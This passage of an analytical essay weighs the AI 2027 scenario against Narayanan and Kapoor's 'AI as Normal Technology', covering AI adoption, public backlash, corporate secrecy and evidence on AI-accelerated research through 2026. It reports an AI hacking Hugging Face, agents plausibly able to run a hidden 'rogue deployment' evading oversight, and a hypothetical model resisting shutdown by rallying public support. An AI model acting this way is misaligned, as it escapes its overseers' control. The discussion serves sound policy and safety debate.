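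The main precedent for this objection is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, factories gained little from electric power. Owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people, and better dynamos would not have made those changes for them.

Early figures for generative AI fit the pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before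 answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to compile about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. To show why, they describe a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It performed well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise cases that doctors had already spotted.

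Law and professional practice slow adoption too. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and doctors who rely on a bad tool may face a malpractice suit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. Cruise, one of the more aggressive developers, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Slow adoption also holds back innovation because AI, as Narayanan put it in slides for the World Bank, has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing.

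### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models would not remove these limits, because capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to tools and accumulated knowledge. Similarly, a very capable AI might have no authority to move money, prescribe drugs or command troops. Narayanan was still making this case in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

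In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people could lose control of AI in two steps. Its growing capability first gives it power, and it then uses that power against people. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure a powerful AI will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to keep AI from gaining power. These measures all give an outsider a chance to intervene before an AI does anything important.

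Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. This matters because in *AI 2027* the AIs' political skill helps to calm the public. Olivia Helen, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), says the prediction is already failing. She cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised persuasion tests for this. Their prediction offers limited comfort even if it is right, because the public in *AI 2027* only has to stay at home and enjoy the new apps, and persuading people to do that takes much less skill than persuading them to make a sacrifice.

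### What the public does on this view

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people influence AI continually as workers, customers, patients, regulators and voters, so the public never faces a moment when it must rise up or lose its chance. At the start of *AI 2027*, most customers refuse to let an AI agent buy things unsupervised. This is a background detail in the story, but on the normal-technology view those customers are already helping to determine how quickly AI is adopted.

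This makes the public more active, though perhaps less than it first appears. A hospital that still runs old software may just not have replaced it yet, and inertia is hardly an exercise of power. A nurse who ignores an AI's advice affects one ward but doesn't change what an AI company trains next. Much of what slows diffusion therefore gives people no leverage over AI companies' leaders.

The public plays only a small part in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They mention that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries because people felt its dangers locally, and that the backlash probably held the industry back badly. They use the case to argue that countries don't race each other to accept accidents at home, but they don't recommend the backlash as a model. They also note that the harsh conditions of the Industrial Revolution helped give rise to socialism,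 that publishers get poor deals from AI companies partly because they can't bargain collectively, and that stronger safety nets would reduce public anxiety about AI. The White House in *AI 2027* takes a similar approach when it tries to placate the public.

The history Narayanan and Kapoor cite involved more mass politics than they discuss. They credit regulation with stopping American industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and garment-making, from competing by cutting corners on safety, but they leave out how people won that regulation. After the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911, unions and huge demonstrations pressed for stricter factory laws, and New York passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of what happens when nobody wins such regulation. Harms were hard to trace to a product, regulators were slow to act, and competition made the feeds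 worse.

Some readers have attributed stronger views to Narayanan and Kapoor than they express in "AI as Normal Technology". A review on the legal site Jotwell takes them to mean that new laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on releasing them openly, because it concentrates control in a few hands. But they support transparency rules, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Their work is also hard to use in defence of mass protest, because they would probably reject the protesters' main demand. They think a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence is imminent.

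By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had become more explicit about democracy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call a government intervention extraordinary if it restricts activity on the basis of anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of government. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. The President's seizure of rival companies' data centres in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has all three. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have legislatures do the ordinary work of preparing society for shocks, but they admit that the federal government is sclerotic, which is a serious admission because their whole view relies on institutions that work.

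### Why they reject a middle ground

Many people have tried to take a position between that of Narayanan and Kapoor and that of Kokotajlo's group. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter warned in September 2025 that mixing the two may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge, because they are different theories of how technology affects society. Kokotajlo's group holds that an AI company that automates its own research can overcome almost any obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Because the theories differ so much, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

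This is also why they don't write scenarios. When Kokotajlo's group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They point out that *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, was eerily accurate about the technology but got the direction of its social effects wrong overall, as he conceded in a podcast with one of them. His record is therefore weakest on how people will respond, which is also the subject with the least research behind it in *AI 2027*.

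Their position has since shifted a little. In 2025 they said their view would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they would then be more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improvement. He added that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The argument about jobs is therefore unchanged, but self-improvement matters more to the dispute than it did in 2025.

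### The joint article

In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen attended a workshop whose participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought both groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025 under the names of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan, Kapoor and Carlini.

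Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust it. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, only faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed such systems within the next decade. They disagree about whether and how strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to develop through long contact with the real world, and that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think automated research will probably produce it within ten years.

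Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kokotajlo's group about safety. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved and that no current AI should control critical systems. But Kokotajlo's group expects every safeguard other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect those safeguards to keep working.

The Asterisk article says governments should employ people who understand AI, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. The most important agreement for this debate is that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so the public should learn quickly about capabilities, safety tests and accidents. None of the eleven points mentions elections, protests, unions or courts. The public's role is to be informed, and the article doesn't say what people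 should do with the information. Even so, the agreement on secrecy is a real concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that the speed at which companies develop AI is less worrying because people can step in when it is deployed.

### Research inside a company

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander largely wrote, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, but that the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The doctors did not need a hospital committee to approve a purchase first. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter countered that such surveys mix risky uses with mundane ones. In the American Medical Association's figures, "use" included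 transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case in that exchange, but Alexander's main argument depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by doctors or lawyers. Inside an AI company, the AI Futures Project says, worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force". The company is both developer and customer, its staff know the product better than anyone, and they don't need a regulator's approval or a patient's consent before giving it more work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that between 2023 and 2025 the company's employees copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their own files. In 2025 and 2026, agents were writing and editing code themselves, sometimes entire files. That change took a few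 years, compared with four decades for the electric factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a researcher still needs data from the outside world, and that some of it comes only from slow experiments on people. Alexander questions how much of this data an AI would need. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how inefficiently AI learned at the time. He also argues that a company with a superintelligence could use it to influence officials and cut red tape, which would weaken the institutions that are supposed to slow it down.

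His argument shows that slow diffusion can't be relied on to delay dangerous capabilities, but not that those capabilities turn into power, because the machine would still need money, equipment and permission from people outside the company. But the gap still weakens the public's position. If the public's influence comes when AI reaches hospitals and offices, it comes after the company has built the thing people might have wanted to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about criminals, who can use AI to do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A company that uses AI on its own research doesn't have to wait for other organisations either.

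Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that its secrecy and unusual dynamics need separate treatment. Alexander considers this a large omission because he thinks military competition will stop governments from controlling civilian AI. In *AI 2027*, fear of China does far more than customer demand to keep the race going after the public turns against it.

Olivia Helen accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion, and she doesn't argue that company research escapes it. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. Her objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little evidence about the technology. She also attacks their claim that no AI will be more intelligent than people working with AI, since any improvement in the machine then counts as an improvement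 in the team. Her counterexample is chess, where by about 2013 the human added nothing to the teams of people and computers that were expected to beat computers alone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards speed in a way that most work doesn't. Helen answers with protein structures and mathematical proofs, where speed wasn't what held people back. If she is right, people could stay formally in charge of decisions they can no longer judge, as OpenBrain's researchers do by September 2027.

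### The predictions at the end of 2026

Most of the joint article's predictions concern 2027 to 2029, but there is already strong evidence on several of them. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI would outscore human experts on all the benchmarks that the leading companies were then citing. One of these is Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many academic subjects. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues, who created the test, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% with tools. Both groups expected this fast progress, so it favours neither side.

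They also agreed that in 2029 AI might still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight. Google researchers tested something similar in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), using 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and slightly altered version of a question. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably exaggerates the problem. The result still favours Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat, since they have always put more weight on reliability.

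The record on adoption also favours Kapoor and Narayanan, though less clearly than it seems to. They had expected AI to spread gradually, and in May 2026 they could cite unemployment below 5% and average economic growth. But low unemployment is no evidence against *AI 2027*, where it barely rises before the October backlash. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers attributed the fall to a lack of hiring, not a wave of layoffs, and named AI as one possible cause. Alexander suggested judging AI's importance by what people pay for it, and on that measure it is spreading fast. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter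 as its adjusted losses widen*.

Two other shared predictions have failed because AI advanced faster than the authors expected. The Asterisk article said that AI couldn't work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticised Google for calling an instruction of many thousands of lines a "single prompt" and for releasing neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with almost no help.

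The article also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 an Anthropic model, working without human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*). This clearly favours Kokotajlo's side, at least in mathematics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that a proof doesn't need patients, roads or anyone's permission, so it is weaker evidence about medicine or economics.

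Narayanan and Kapoor set themselves a bolder test in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A team of ten professional forecasters fared better against AI, finishing in a statistical tie with the ten best bots, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. Strictly speaking, the prediction still holds, but it will be wrong if the bots pull ahead of the professionals. If they stay level, that will support the idea that people were already near the limit of what anyone can foresee.

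Their agreement depended most on the prediction that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2025 the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, their group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *AI 2027* uses a different measure, but a doubling in October 2026 falls between the speed-ups it gives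 OpenBrain for early 2026 and January 2027.

Google DeepMind's experience fits the normal-technology view better. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company did not see its AI progress speed up significantly. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of bottleneck. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

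People outside these companies can't easily settle the matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A company worried about a race has good reason to take that risk seriously. But the redactions also mean that information about whether an intelligence explosion is beginning, which both groups wanted the public to have quickly, is some of the hardest to get.

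## Public backlash as a brake, and the reply that it would come too late

A company can hide the evidence that its research is speeding up, but Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, doubts that it could escape the consequences for long. He published *Homeostatic AI Progress* in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 7 April 2025, four days after *AI 2027* came out. The essay argues that very fast AI progress slows itself down, because the faster AI improves and spreads, the more resistance it meets. The title refers to homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature steady by, for example, sweating more as it gets hotter.

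### Three kinds of friction

Some of the resistance comes from inside the companies. When a product catches on, its maker has to hire people for marketing, reliability and legal work, and then managers for those people. Leicht thinks this makes a company worse at inventing things. He compares Google in the 2020s with a good start-up, and points out that neither Bell Labs nor RAND stayed as good as it was in its best years. *AI 2027* has a start-up become the most important company in the world in under two years, and he would expect growth that fast to visibly strain the company. He also doubts that a nimbler rival would overtake the leaders, because the leaders have already signed contracts for the scarce chips. But he considers this the weakest of the effects he describes and doesn't try to measure it.

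Leicht's argument about computing power is firmer. Chip factories and power supplies take years to expand, so decisions made by 2025 largely fixed how much computing power would exist in 2027. The more useful AI becomes, the more of that computing power goes to serving customers, and the less is left for developing the next model. If an agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as much, it needs four times the computing power, and prices falling by two-thirds each year don't offset that. Leicht thinks a government in charge of the project would face the same choice. If a model was impressive enough to justify taking over the project, the armed forces would want to use it everywhere, especially if China might be about to deploy its own.

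Leicht suggests that the pace of change matters as much as its size. The mechanisation of weaving came suddenly and led to violent uprisings, while that of farming came slowly enough for people to move to the cities and find other work. He thinks *AI 2027* is wrong to have the President ignore pleas to regulate even after a cheap AI worker goes on sale. In his view, a president elected on a promise of jobs would probably crack down, and if he didn't, the 2028 Democratic candidate or a state government could win a lot of support by doing so.

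This differs from how Kokotajlo and his co-authors usually treat setbacks. When the technology writer Azeem Azhar estimated that tariffs could add 15% to 17% to the cost of a leading AI data centre, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% loss is worth about six weeks of growth. They think economic setbacks probably cause a constant percentage loss, which exponential growth soon makes up. If the public only made AI somewhat more expensive, it would hardly delay progress. The frictions Leicht describes are more serious because they increase with the speed of progress, although he doesn't estimate how steeply.

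### Forecasts of a harsher politics

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, most voters in March 2028 want AI to stop, but no candidate offers to stop it. *Artificial Debates*, written by a blogger, predicts instead, under the heading "Artificial Populism", that some opportunistic party will notice how much people dislike AI and build a professional movement around that dislike. The movement would demand a ban, rather than the careful regulation that most writers on AI policy have in mind.

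Part of the blogger's case is that "They're taking your jobs and we'll stop them" is easier to sell than a retraining programme. The blogger also expects little opposition, because even the people who like AI best have mixed feelings about it and won't turn up at a town hall to defend a data centre. And a populist could ask why anyone is building a technology that its own makers call dangerous. The blogger thinks the industry has no good answer, because it focused on persuading decision makers and never made the case for AI to everyone else. PauseAI's organisers also think angry people need something to join and hope to build it themselves, but the blogger thinks an ambitious politician may do so first.

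The blogger cites the precedent of Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many people liked it. This is good evidence that a democracy can ban something popular, but not that it can do so quickly. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, had been working on it since 1893, and the national ban took effect in 1920.

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. His *The Coming AI Backlash* starts from two studies which found that the abilities of leading models had been doubling about every four months. Eight more doublings before the election would make them roughly 250 times more capable, though it is hard to say what that would mean in practice. He thinks voters will react to lost jobs, AI-assisted hacking and government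 surveillance, and that neither today's near-absence of federal rules nor a "draconian pause" could survive the pressure. He worries most that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is to write bad rules in a hurry during a crisis, which might hurt American companies without protecting anyone. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, set up within weeks of the October scandal, is a fair example of a hurried response to a crisis.

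The election forecaster Nate Silver reaches a similar view in *The singularity won't be gentle* (2026), whose title is a reply to Sam Altman's optimistic essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Silver argues that if AI has even a good part of the impact Silicon Valley expects, it will badly disrupt politics, and that the technology industry is not good enough at politics to see this coming. He also expects disruption to the creative professions to have an outsized effect. This is plausible, because writers who lose work can write about it and may get a hearing more easily than warehouse workers would.

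An angry public might still demand things that don't affect the research. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, thinks that from now on most people who protest about AI or regulate it will care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims. Such a movement could be very large and still focus on children's chatbots, electricity bills or payments to laid-off workers. The forecasts of harsher politics suggest that larger concessions are likely, but they don't show that those concessions would affect a secret training run.

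### Harms and the public that shrugs

Max Harms thinks *AI 2027* makes the opposite mistake. In his MIRI review, he expects that by the summer of 2027 most people will have found a clever excuse for believing either that AI will never be any good or that strong AI won't change anything. He predicts that few people will see what the best models can do, because running them at full strength will cost thousands of dollars a month. He doesn't expect demonstrations to convince people, since they can be faked and others will keep posting examples of AI being stupid. When the *New York Times* publishes the leaked memo, Harms expects serious people to call the story overblown and everyone else to be distracted by the latest news about the President. Even in the scenario, only 20% of Americans then call AI the country's biggest problem, which Harms takes to mean that the vast majority still aren't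 taking it seriously.

He is also confused by OpenBrain's terrible ratings in the race ending, since he expects the company and its models to be better at public relations. He thinks that by 2028 most people would see AI as a solution, and some would regard the AIs as people. If the company tried to shut down a model like Agent-4, he expects it would start a grassroots campaign for its own freedom, with some human support, so mass politics might work in the AI's favour.

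Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24% in spring 2025 and would only fall further as people lost their jobs. This is a reasonable answer about approval, but it doesn't address salience, the stronger part of Harms's criticism. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained had made the opposite objection, that they underestimated how upset people would be by AI that can hack on its own. They stood by their forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the top problem at that stage, partly because its scariest abilities would stay secret. Their scenario therefore has the public staying calm until it learns about those abilities, while Harms expects people to stay fairly calm even after learning a good deal.

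If he is right, the authors hardly need secrecy to explain why the public fails to act. Harms thinks secrecy will be poor, because he expects rival companies to stay within a couple of months of each other, staff to gossip, and companies to keep publishing their models to attract employees and investors. He and Leicht agree that companies have to make their work public, but only Leicht expects this to cause them political trouble.

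### The authors' reply to Leicht

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that all the effects Leicht describes are real and important. They reply, as he had predicted, that the decisive work happens before most of these effects begin. In their scenario, a company does most of its AI development behind closed doors, while the rest of society uses AI about as much as before. This would weaken the backlash and other effects too, because the company needs no sales department for a model that outsiders can't buy, and it can use the computing power that would have served customers for research.

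They also think the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would be enough to keep a company's investors happy for that long. Their example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion without having made a product. They claim only that companies would have more freedom to decide what to release, not that development would be completely secret.

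Leicht had already answered this in the original essay. He argues that building superintelligence will soon cost a sizeable share of a large country's annual output, and that nobody will keep paying for it without evidence of what AI does in the real world. He thinks a few contributions to secret military programmes would not be convincing enough. Companies would need "deployment at scale", which would bring lost jobs, frightened customers and politicians looking for a cause.

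The reply to Leicht therefore holds only if a company can raise enough money without releasing its newest models widely, keep its work secret long enough to delay public alarm, and complete an intelligence explosion before there is an effective political response. These conditions depend on each other, because a company that needs only six months can succeed with less money and weaker secrecy than one that needs four years.

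### Money without mass release

Safe Superintelligence was valued at $30 billion when the paper cited it, but it had raised only about a tenth of that. Although that is a lot for a company with no product, it is very little for building data centres on OpenBrain's scale. The investment shows that some investors will fund a company before it has a product, but not that they would fund the whole project that way.

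The leading AI companies have funded themselves partly by selling products. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. He notes that more revenue also means more money for computing power. But OpenAI still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's report on its results. Four quarters like that would require more than $40 billion in outside funding.

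On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. This supports Leicht's view that projects of this size end up depending on wide deployment, since Anthropic had built its business on paying customers. Public shareholders can also change their minds daily. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week, though by 4 December they were about 45% above it. Harms had expected companies to keep releasing models partly to keep their stock prices up, and Anthropic has more reason to do so now that it is listed.

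The listing also helps the authors' case, because Anthropic now has the money. If an intelligence explosion took only a year, a company could raise cash on the strength of its old products and spend it on research that customers never see. Neither side put much weight on this possibility in 2025. Leicht wrote as if a company would have to choose between deploying AI and hiding it, and Kokotajlo's group emphasised private demonstrations. By late 2026 the leading companies were selling one generation of models while using a stronger one themselves, and a company can use older models to fund newer ones, at least for a while.

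Such an arrangement wouldn't protect a company from every kind of backlash. The models on sale can still put people out of work, and people can be angry about that without knowing about a secret successor. But people whose complaint is about last year's model may well accept compensation for the harm it did.

### Leaks, filings and redactions

The condition about secrecy looked half met at the end of 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. The strongest systems were inside the companies, as *AI 2027* had predicted. The companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal for safety reasons, and some thought the companies should stop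 training new ones altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

But in *AI 2027* the public first hears of a secret model nine months after Agent-2 appears, whereas real companies advertised their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Accidents revealed more. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A company can choose when to announce a proof, but it has much less control over the news once its model has broken into somebody else's computers.

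Between March and June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let an outside evaluator, METR, examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its published conclusion that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human knowing about it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a whistleblower has to leak a warning of that kind.

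The public received less precise information than the companies had, and the difference could matter. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early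 warning threshold.

The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left outsiders more confident than Anthropic was. METR's correction came three months later. A three-month lag would do little harm over a decade of gradual progress, but it would take up a quarter of an intelligence explosion that lasted a year.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares led to more disclosure. In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold,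 though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The order of events doesn't prove that METR or Cotra caused the change. Still, a company asking the public for $81 billion has to describe its risks in writing, which OpenBrain never has to do.

AP (2026) reported the main finding, that AI research was accelerating, on the day METR published its assessment, and a San Diego television station carried the story on its website. The public could learn about the finding, but Anthropic's redactions kept them from checking it. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

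Companies can also keep secrets by making their employees nervous. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but the three feared that the company's messages about them had discouraged open disagreement.

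*AI 2027* anticipated something close to this when it had OpenBrain dismiss staff who sympathised with AI safety. Nobody outside notices in the story, but the real dismissals became international news within days, and more than two dozen people still spoke to Mills six weeks later. Resignations have sometimes had a similar effect. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose his shares for it. The publicity led OpenAI to release former employees from such agreements. His own career is therefore some evidence that a company can't keep its worried staff quiet.

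The record suggests that companies can hide details for months but probably can't hide a dangerous model's existence for long. The authors' reply to Leicht is consistent with this, because it never required total secrecy. The plot of *AI 2027* is harder to reconcile with it, because so much of the public's alarm there depends on a single leak in October. A public that hears a little bad news every month may organise earlier than the one in the story. Or it may get used to the news, as Harms would expect, and barely react when something much worse comes out.

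### A year, or longer

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks the one-year estimate depends on everything speeding up together. He points out that in the forecast, superintelligence takes about a hundred years of research without AI's help and about a year with it. He puts the required speed-up at 250 times. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if a fraction *b* of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can't go more than 1/*b* times faster. If 1% of AI research still had to run at the old speed, the limit would be 100 times. To go 250 times faster, that share would have to fall to 0.4%.

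Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse an answer by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He says that by the time of the largest speed-ups, the AIs are better than the best human researchers at every part of the job, so no part has to wait for a person. He takes the limit on computing power for experiments more seriously, but thinks better judgement could get much more out of it. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median employee, and that a sufficiently superhuman AI might do a hundred times better than the best. He more or less admits that this extrapolates far beyond anything people have observed.

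The public's chances of slowing AI development depend on this disagreement. If bottlenecks held the average speed-up to 25 times, the same hundred years of research would take four years. Any four-year period in the United States includes a presidential election and two congressional ones, so there would be time for several scandals, a new government and perhaps a law. If the research took only one year, all of it could happen between elections.

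METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing records and surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it dropped to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, where AI does best.

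Doubling the speed of research falls far short of an intelligence explosion, since a hundred years of research would still take fifty. Agent-4's copies work at about 52 times the normal speed. The one-year estimate requires the acceleration to compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the world several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

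Google DeepMind's October report of no significant speed-up is the best evidence against a short intelligence explosion. If one leading company can have AI write most of its code without moving noticeably faster, the speed-up at Anthropic may depend on conditions there or on how METR measured it. But in November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help had contributed to a faster launch schedule. That supports the claim that AI will speed up research, but counts against the claim that the progress will be secret, because at Google, at least, faster research has so far meant that the public gets new models sooner.

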